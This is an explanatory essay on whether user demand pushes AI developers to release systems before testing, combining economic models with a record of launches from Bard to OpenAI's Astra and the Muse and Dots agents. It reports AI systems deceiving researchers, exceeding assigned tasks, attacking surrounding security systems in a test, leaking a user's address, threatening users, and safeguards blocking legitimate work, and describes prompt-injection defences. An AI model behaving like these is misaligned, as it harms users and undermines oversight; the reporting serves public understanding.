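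To find out whether users' trust is deserved, a developer has to measure how often the system is wrong and what people do when it is. For example, the developer could give volunteers a set of answers it has already checked, some of them wrong, and count how many of the right and wrong ones they accept. It could also compare new and experienced users on the same set to see whether experience helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

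## How can user demand make early release pay?

A developer can't tell from its users' behaviour how often its system fails, so it has to run tests, which take time. How much a company loses by waiting depends largely on users. If they adopt the first system that is useful enough, stay with it, and can't see whether anyone has tested it, a company that waits will lose users and get little credit for its caution. Economists worked out these effects for other products, from used cars to office software, long before chatbots existed. Their theories explain how early release can be each company's best choice even when all of them would do better if they all waited, and when it isn't the best choice.

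### What a developer gains by being first

Suppose the claims handler gets one chatbot in January and an equally good rival comes out in July. By then she has learned how to phrase her requests, saved prompts for her most common letters and perhaps paid for a year's subscription. Starting again would take several afternoons. Economists call this a switching cost, and she has no reason to move unless the rival is better by at least that much. She may also never try the rival, out of habit. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) describes a related theory, in which people who have used the first brand successfully know that it works but can't be sure that a later brand will.

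A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable as more people use it, as the telephone did. These effects are probably weaker for chatbots, since the handler's letters don't improve when a stranger starts using the same one. They could still arise indirectly, because her colleagues can share their prompts with her and other software companies may build add-ons for the most popular chatbot first.

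A developer that releases early also collects data. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, includes data among the resources that a company may be able to secure before its rivals. From records of real use, a developer can learn what people want and where they give up, but much less about errors that users don't notice. A head start in data therefore probably improves a system's usefulness more than its safety.

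According to Lieberman's (2010) encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, being first brings a lasting benefit only if at least one of four conditions holds: the company can keep its technology to itself, it can secure scarce resources early, its customers face switching costs, or its product has network effects. Lieberman adds that rivals easily overtake a pioneer's technology where progress is rapid, and that scarce resources seldom give a large advantage in practice. AI is progressing very rapidly, so a lasting advantage would have to come mainly from users who stay because of switching costs or network effects.

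Some users stay with a model they adopt early. *State of AI* (2026) analysed activity on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many companies' models. Most people who tried a model soon left it. But about 40 per cent of those who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, were still active in the fifth month, far more than among people who started later. The study attributes this to these models being the first to do some job well enough, after which users built their own systems around them. It inferred this from the pattern of use and did not test it. If it is right, a developer that releases first keeps its early users only if the model also works well enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never gained a loyal group of early users.

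In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found signs of both loyalty and easy switching in OpenRouter's data for early 2025. Use of an improved model jumped and then settled within a few weeks, and popular apps used several companies' models at once. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in use, even though it cost more than twice as much and scored 60.4 per cent on a coding test against Gemini's 72.9. Its users may have valued something the test did not measure, or found that it worked better with their tools. Gemini was also only weeks old, and Google at first limited how much anyone could use it. Neither study covers people who use a company's own app, as the claims handler does.

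### Why testing may win few users

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why sellers get little reward for quality that buyers can't see. Erlei and colleagues later based their simulated market on this theory. The computer-security researcher Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, illustrates it with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Buyers notice that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000.

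Akerlof showed that such a market can disappear. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so a buyer can expect a car worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than p at any price, so nobody buys.

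A developer that tests for six months is like someone selling a good used car. Users who can't see the difference won't pay more for its product, and some will already have subscribed to a competitor's. Akerlof also observed that when buyers judge by an average, the reward for quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. If people judge AI in general by what they read in the news, one company's careful testing slightly improves the reputation of every company, including those that did no testing.

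A chatbot's quality can be harder to judge than a used car's. A car's owner learns its quality by driving it, but a claims handler could use a chatbot for years without learning how often it misstates a policy. Economists call products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them "credence goods", and medical treatment is a common example. The sellers in Akerlof's used-car model also know which cars are bad, whereas a developer that skips a test doesn't know how safe its system is and can release a dangerous one in good faith. Askell and colleagues point out that an overconfident company may invest too little in safety.

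Akerlof described several remedies, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed buyers punish the seller by not buying again. Neither helps much if the buyer never discovers the fault.

### When the harm falls on others

Even users who could see every fault in a product would have little reason to avoid one that hurts somebody else. Anderson, borrowing an example from the economist Hal Varian, notes that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon. The claims handler has similarly little reason to avoid a chatbot whose mistakes hurt only policyholders.

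Askell and colleagues expect many of AI's harms to fall on people other than the buyer. Software that helps courts assess defendants before trial, for instance, is more likely to harm the defendants than the courts that buy it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, have so many causes that nobody could hold one company responsible. Others could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

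Anderson's account of cash-machine fraud suggests that who bears the loss matters a great deal. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered much more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks. The countries no doubt differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if American banks focused their spending on preventing losses because they had to bear them.

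### The precedent in software

Anderson used these ideas to explain why companies kept selling insecure software. The first copy of a program may cost millions to make, while later copies cost almost nothing. A program's value to each user also depends on how many others have it, and switching is expensive for customers. These conditions favour a few dominant firms, so entering a market quickly is extremely important. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets, rather than a moral failing of Microsoft or Bill Gates.

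Security could even make an operating system less attractive to the outside programmers who wrote applications for it, because strict controls made their work harder. Those applications drew customers, so a company competing for programmers had a reason to leave the controls out and let users deal with the consequences.

The problem persisted as technology changed after 2001. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore as saying that programmers had better tools and training than ten years earlier, but little economic incentive to use them. OODA Loop's *Why everything is hackable* (2017) reproduces an article saying that time spent on secure code "is time not spent adding customers".

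AI fits this precedent imperfectly. Its weaker network effects should make being first less valuable than it was for an operating system. But a company can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, which makes it more tempting to release now and repair later, even though the repair will not help a policyholder who has already lost her claim. Anderson also supports his argument with examples and did not compare how companies fared when they shipped early with how they fared when they waited.

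### A game with two developers

A simple game shows how these effects combine. Two firms with equally useful chatbots compete for a market worth 100. Each can release its chatbot now without testing it, or wait and test it first.

If they release at the same time, early or late, they get 50 each. If only one releases early, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A serious incident does harm worth 200. Its probability is 0.3 for an untested system and 0.1 for a tested one, and the firm responsible bears a quarter of the harm, or 50. An untested system therefore costs its maker 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, and a tested one costs 0.1 × 50 = 5. These are one firm's payoffs:

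| | If its rival releases early | If its rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | 50 − 15 = **35** | 80 − 15 = **65** |
| Wait and test | 20 − 5 = **15** | 50 − 5 = **45** |

If the rival releases early, the firm gets 35 by doing the same and 15 by waiting. If the rival waits, the firm gets 65 by releasing early and 45 by waiting. Early release is better either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early and get 35 each, although they would get 45 each if both waited. The public loses more than the firms do. Total expected harm is 40 when both wait and 120 when both release early, and the public's share of it rises from 30 to 90.

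Early release pays when:

*market gain from being first > added probability of an incident × harm × share of the harm the firm bears*

Here the market gain is 30, because a firm that moves first gets 80 instead of 50, or 50 instead of 20. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 200 × 0.25 = 10. Changing one figure at a time gives different results:

| Change | Gain from being first | Added cost to the firm | Better choice |
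|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | Release early |
| The firm bears all the harm | 30 | 40 | Wait |
| A lone early releaser gets only 58 | 8 | 10 | Wait |
| Testing removes all risk | 30 | 15 | Release early |
| An incident does harm worth 1,000 | 30 | 50 | Wait |

Waiting would become the better choice only if the firm bore more than three quarters of the harm. Better tests alone would not be enough, since even a perfect test saves the firm only 15. Liability rules and other policies can change each of these terms.

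The 80 to 20 split represents user demand. It assumes that most people take the first useful chatbot and keep it after a tested one arrives. If more than a quarter of the early releaser's users then switched to the tested product, the gain from being first would fall below 10 and both firms would wait. So, with these figures, the market would reward safety even if only a sizeable minority of users recognised the safer product and switched to it.

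Askell and colleagues analyse games of this general kind and conclude that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do the same. Trust alone doesn't help here, because a firm gets 20 more by releasing early even if it is certain that its rival will wait. Trust would matter if joint caution made the market grow. Suppose that when both firms test, greater public confidence makes the market worth 150, so that each gets 75 − 5 = 70. Waiting is now the better reply to a rival that waits, by 70 to 65, but early release is still the better reply to a rival that releases early. If p is the probability that the rival waits, waiting pays when:

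70p + 15(1 − p) > 65p + 35(1 − p)

This is true only if p is above 0.8, so each firm would need to be more than 80 per cent sure of the other.

The figures are invented, and the game leaves out a lot. Real companies release one version after another, so they can build up trust or retaliate, and Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is generally easier in such repeated games. The game also assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption for much of their analysis but find it implausible, and they warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can make them behave that way.

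### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which customers play no part. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

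A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

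s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity is only 0.5, they choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.

Information about capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with μ and e equal to 1, the risk is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67 per cent if each knows only its own or if both are public. When capabilities are public, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead over the second team allows, so the risk is greater when the race is close.

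The firms in the release game take risks because other people bear most of the harm. In this race, a disaster would wipe out everything the winner hoped to gain, but teams still cut precautions because they so badly want to avoid losing. Making companies pay for harm might therefore not be enough if they believe one of them is about to win everything.

Chatbot companies are not obviously in such a race, since rivals have taken more than half of the market despite ChatGPT's early lead. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows that competition can reduce safety, but it gives no reason to blame users.

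### When competition rewards safety

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Askell and colleagues set out what standard economic theory requires for a market to reward safety. Companies have to know how safe their products are, and customers have to be able to find out, either before release or from the harm that follows. Customers have to prefer safer products and act on that preference. An unsafe product will then sell for less or not at all, and its maker may face lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation.

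Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. In terms of the release game, a drug company bears a larger share of the harm.

They also concede that being first may not be worth much in AI, and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic possibilities. Historical evidence gives some support to their doubt about being first. Golder and Tellis used old publications to trace who came first in 50 product categories. In disposable nappies, for example, Chux was on sale 11 years before Pampers. They included many pioneers that earlier researchers had missed because the companies had gone out of business. In the 36 categories with enough information,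 47 per cent of pioneers had failed, their average market share was 10 per cent, and only 11 per cent still led the market.

The most successful companies were those that led once sales began to grow quickly. On average, they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8 per cent had failed, and 53 per cent still led. Followers can copy a pioneer's work cheaply and learn from its mistakes, and Montgomery and Lieberman (1988) add in *First Movers Advantages* that established firms are often slow to adapt when technology changes. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* cites research by Suarez and Lanzolla, who found that pioneers did better in slow-moving markets without important technological advances, which does not describe AI.

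This evidence makes a first-mover gain of 30 seem high, but it doesn't show that a developer can safely wait for six months of tests. A company could enter years after the pioneer and still hurry to beat the other followers. Golder and Tellis attribute the success of early leaders to spotting an opportunity and spending heavily on it, which is compatible with rushing. They also suggest that companies hurry despite the poor odds because a small chance of dominating a market can be worth a lot, and because a pioneer has the market to itself for a while. A company that overestimates its chances will also release early, because it acts on the gain it expects.

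Another objection is that a bad launch damages a company's reputation. To add this to the game, suppose an incident also costs the firm future business worth R. Early release then pays as long as 30 > 0.2 × (50 + R), so R would have to exceed 100, the value of the whole market, to make the firm wait. Reputation matters more if being first is worth less. With a first-mover gain of 15, an R just over 25 would be enough. But a company's reputation suffers only if people hear about the harm, blame the company and care. Grok, for example, gained users during the scandal over its images.

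Business customers may be harder to satisfy than the public. An insurer buying a chatbot for a thousand employees can refuse to sign without seeing test results, which gives developers that want such contracts a reason to test. Anderson's experience of computer security suggests that this works less well than it should. He observes that managers often knowingly buy second-rate products from big-name suppliers because they are unlikely to be fired for it.

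The tests can also be poor. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated the security of products it was going to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, sellers paid commercial laboratories to do the evaluations, so they could shop around for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under the Common Criteria and found the results unsatisfactory in all of them.

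Much use of AI at work also bypasses the purchasing department, since most employees who use it choose free public tools. When an insurer does insist on evidence, its lawyers will probably ask first about harm to the insurer, such as leaked files. They have less reason to ask how many policyholders would have valid claims denied, unless a court or regulator could make the insurer pay for those denials.

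## Have AI developers released early because of user demand?

The game with two developers, in which each firm gains by releasing its chatbot untested, uses invented figures, so it isn't evidence of what real companies did. Their record since 2022 is mixed. Journalists have reported that Google and OpenAI hurried safety work to keep up with rivals, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both added provisions about rivals to their safety policies. In 2026, however, OpenAI delayed one model, held back another and paused some of its training. Companies hurry partly because they compete for users, but there is little evidence of a company cutting a safety step because of what its own users wanted.

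### What would count as evidence

A faulty product is not necessarily an early one, because its maker may have run every test it planned and missed the fault. To show that user demand caused an early release, someone would need evidence that:

- the company shortened or skipped a safety step, such as a test it had promised or a period of testing it had allowed for earlier models;
- documents or people involved connect that decision to users, or to rivals who might win them;
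- no other explanation, such as pressure from investors or a faster way of testing, fits the facts as well.

Evidence that a company released a system early because of its rivals is only indirect evidence that users were a cause. Users are part of the cause if the company feared losing subscribers, even if none of them wanted a less safe product, but they have little to do with it if the company hurried because it wanted a better model for its own research. Sign-ups after a launch can't have caused it, although the company may have launched because it expected them.

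### The rush to answer ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing, the next day.

Google's launch advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb telescope. Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited people to five questions per conversation. Microsoft said in its defence that it could improve this kind of product only by having people use it.

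These faults don't show that either company skipped a safety step, but there is better evidence about Google. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the head of the team reviewing Bard's ethical risks had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that senior managers had seen the list of risks and approved a limited, experimental launch. So Google did review Bard, but apparently launched it despite an unfavourable result.

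Users probably mattered a good deal here. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and ChatGPT gave people another way to look things up. But investors worried about the same threat. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day news of the telescope mistake spread. Nobody outside Google can say whether its managers were more afraid of losing users or alarming shareholders.

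### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The strongest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to present the model before Google's developer conference, which began on 14 May. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners on safety.

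If these reports are right, OpenAI shortened a safety step because of a rival and chose the early date to get attention. Attention can bring in investors and software developers as well as users, so the reports are stronger evidence of pressure from competition than from users.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its safety policy shortly after these reports.

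OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a different explanation for shorter tests. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up with "this faster cadence". It said experts would still examine some questions in depth.

This defence is reasonable up to a point. A computer can run more tests in a day than a person can in a month, and a small change to a well-tested model may need less checking than a new one. But automated tests mostly check for faults that somebody has already thought of, and are less likely to find the kind that takes an expert two months to notice. OpenAI also described fitting its tests to the pace of its releases, where a more cautious company might have delayed releases to allow more testing.

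### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

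One argument for the clause is unrelated to winning users. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by refusing to help them, while its safeguards still inconvenience honest customers as much as before. The weakness is that OpenAI would be judging its own contribution against a risk that the rival has already raised. Several companies could each add a little to that risk and claim to have made no meaningful difference.

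If every company followed OpenAI's rule, none would be the first to lower its safeguards. But a company without such a rule could do so first, so the rule gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards.

The clause permits an early release but has not yet led to one. OpenAI did not invoke it in its announcements about Astra, the powerful model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, and tightened its safeguards during that time.

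Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic openly linked the change to its rivals. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

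In the announcement itself, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had acted slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
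- Some of the safeguards that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that the highest standard of security against theft was not currently possible.

User demand is not among these reasons. That is weak evidence that it played no part, since a company that depended on impatient subscribers would probably not say so. But demand does not easily explain the security reason, because one company could not keep out the best-equipped government hackers even if its users were willing to wait.

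Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question about biological risk, but it said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Developers are therefore releasing models faster than scientists can complete some of the studies that would show how dangerous those models are. Anthropic says it responds by applying the stricter safeguards when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

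Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic did give up a safety step it had promised, but it did so before its models had reached the higher levels, and its announcement doesn't identify any model that it released sooner as a result.

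### Muse and Dots

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI both launched personal agents, which can send emails and buy things through a user's own accounts. If a chatbot invents an exclusion clause while drafting a letter, an insurance claims handler can notice the error before she sends it, but an agent could send the letter without her checking it.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) wrote that Meta's staff had been using it since early 2026, and that letting it run unattended with access to their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta had also run its own attacks on the system and paid outside researchers to find faults.

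The main danger Meta designed against was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Muse runs in a sealed-off part of a computer dedicated to one user. It never receives the user's real passwords, and everything it does in the outside world must pass through a checkpoint it can't override. At launch, Meta opened its bug bounty program to anyone, with up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affected a single user.

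Sheasha acknowledged that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". He expected the protections to make them much rarer and less harmful, but this was a prediction rather than a measured failure rate. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) simply called the agent secure and private.

Muse soon showed serious faults. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over. Meta also ended an internal experiment in which human contractors handled calls for Muse, after employees raised privacy concerns.

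Muse kept growing despite these incidents. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up in a month and a half. Many of them had probably never heard about the address.

Muse is good evidence that people will adopt an agent before anyone has shown it to be safe, but much weaker evidence that demand made Meta hurry. Meta spent months testing Muse, and there is no sign that it skipped a planned step. Meta also could not be sure of the demand. Ortutay (2026) ended *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* by asking whether people would use it. Meta may have acted on the demand it hoped for, but Zuckerberg had also said in August that he had a broader ambition, to give everyone a capable agent of their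 own.

OpenAI announced its agents, called dots, three weeks after Muse. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* listed scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks. According to TechSpot, they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a dot does research without being asked, it can read information but can't send messages or change anything. It needs the user's approval to buy something, and only the user can change a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also described rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

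OpenAI could hardly have built Dots in the three weeks between Muse and Dots. It presented Dots at its developer conference, and a date fixed in advance explains the timing at least as well as a hurried reply to Muse does. It also released Dots in stages, first to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that people paying $20 a month got access on 2 December. The conference may have made OpenAI hurry, as Google's apparently had in 2024, but there is no comparable report of OpenAI shortening its tests.

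### The models that developers held back

If user demand always prevailed, developers would never keep a strong model waiting. OpenAI did so twice in the second half of 2026.

The first was Astra. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the company then found that it might be even more capable of such attacks. OpenAI set out what it did next in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

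| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the break-in | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
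| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and that its safeguards were good enough for release |

A model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

OpenAI reported that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring its models added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers.

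OpenAI also had some evidence of improved safety to show for the wait. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures from artificial conditions, but its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), also covers evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

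Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and that report. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the original timing of the release was unclear, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay. It also quoted a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of the delay. After the break-in, though, the company had other reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits, and warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its abilities.

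OpenAI then held back the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled an October launch because the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. TechSpot called the decision a delay and reported the explanation from OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

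This case is particularly informative because users would presumably have liked the model's persistence, which made it both more useful and less safe. OpenAI gave priority to safety. It could afford to because it was still selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. Less than 24 hours later, it launched Dots, which ran on that older model. The same decision would have been much more expensive for a company with nothing else to sell.

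Some Chinese companies have also become more careful. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, though it may have done so to charge for access. Until recently, such care was rarely visible. Thorbecke cited an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which developers published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent, about 31 models. They may have tested some of the others without publishing the results.

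She attributed the change to debates abroad and the Chinese government's plans for legislation, not to customers. Users may have had little influence on this caution, just as they had little influence on some of the early releases.

### Does release reveal faults that laboratories miss?

Companies can argue for releasing before they have found every fault because some faults appear only in real use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that assessing models both before and after release helps the company better understand hazards as they emerge in the real world. Microsoft had defended Bing's chatbot in much the same way.

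Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose an agent gives away a home address once in every million tasks. If 1,000 employees each set it 100 tasks, they have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If 10,000 outside users then each set it ten tasks a day for a month, the chance rises to 95 per cent. A developer could not easily reproduce those three million real tasks in a laboratory.

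But the same arithmetic is a reason to prefer a small release to a large one. The month-long trial would expose about three addresses. If 10 million people each set the agent ten tasks on the first day, the agent would expose about 100 addresses before the developer had time to react. The argument therefore supports starting with a small group, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking functions. It offers much less support for letting an agent spread to millions of people within weeks.

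The method also fails if the developer can't fix a fault after finding it. For instance, no company can recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's own framework gives priority to severe risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable", so OpenAI expects to prepare for some harms before any user encounters them.

Companies that make this argument may well believe it. But it supports releasing early, which a company eager for users would want to do anyway, so it can't establish why they did.

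### Investors, research and China

Pressure from investors is the strongest alternative to user demand as an explanation for haste. In September, Mills (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever. Mills also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, which the leading developers will have to earn back.

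Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) repeated a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI. Another investor, however, told the outlet that the warnings were credible.

Pressure from investors is partly indirect pressure from users, because shareholders value a company for the revenue they expect, and much of that comes from customers. One reason Mills gave for staying ahead was to keep customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download. The two pressures can still differ, since a company might rush out a model to impress investors when its users are content with the old one.

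Companies competing over research have a reason to train and use a new model quickly even if they never sell it, because they use their best models to build better ones. Much of what OpenAI paused in August 2026 was training and internal work, and the drawback it described was delay to research. Consumer demand can account for the earlier pace of that work only through the products OpenAI hoped it would eventually produce.

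Competition with China is a common argument against slowing down. Mills quoted President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and Thorbecke described the "but-China" argument as an American favourite. Competition with China is probably a better explanation for why the government has not made companies wait than for why a company launched a product in a given week. Neither OpenAI's announcements about Astra nor Anthropic's explanation of its new policy mentioned China.

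To separate the pressures from users, investors and research rivals, researchers would need to see what companies did when only one of these pressures changed. If users were the main cause of early releases, researchers would expect less safety testing after a company lost subscribers, mostly for consumer products. If investors were the main cause, they would expect less testing before share sales and important financial results. If research rivalry were the main cause, they would expect companies to cut safeguards on internal models too. Only the companies have the records to check this.

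### How much of the record can be put down to users?

| Case | Did a safety step suffer? | Documented link | Other plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Reportedly, managers went ahead despite a negative review | A rival that threatened search | Fear of alarming investors |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Reportedly, one week for major tests | A rival's conference | Publicity aimed at investors and software developers |
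| OpenAI's testing, 2025 | Less time, but the company says it tests more efficiently | Competition, according to people involved | Automation and smaller updates |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, 2025 | Not so far | Rivals' safeguards | Less benefit from caution if a rival has none |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | It withdrew a promise to pause | Rivals that would not pause | Unclear thresholds, and safeguards no company can provide alone |
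| Muse, 2026 | None known | None to existing users | Meta's own ambitions |
| Dots, 2026 | None known | Press comparisons with Muse | The date of a conference |

Nearly every case involved competition between developers, and users mattered mostly because developers were competing for them. Bard and the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o come closest to meeting all the conditions, but even in those cases the wish to win users is hard to separate from the wish to impress investors. The clearest direct link between users' preferences and a release is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company launched after a favourable A/B test.

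Users' indifference to safety evidence probably matters more than any impatience, because it lets a company that hurries keep the users it wins. But it doesn't force companies to hurry. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI then slowed down alone for a few weeks. A month later, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reported Amodei's call for developers to slow down together.

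## What happened when user approval decided a launch?

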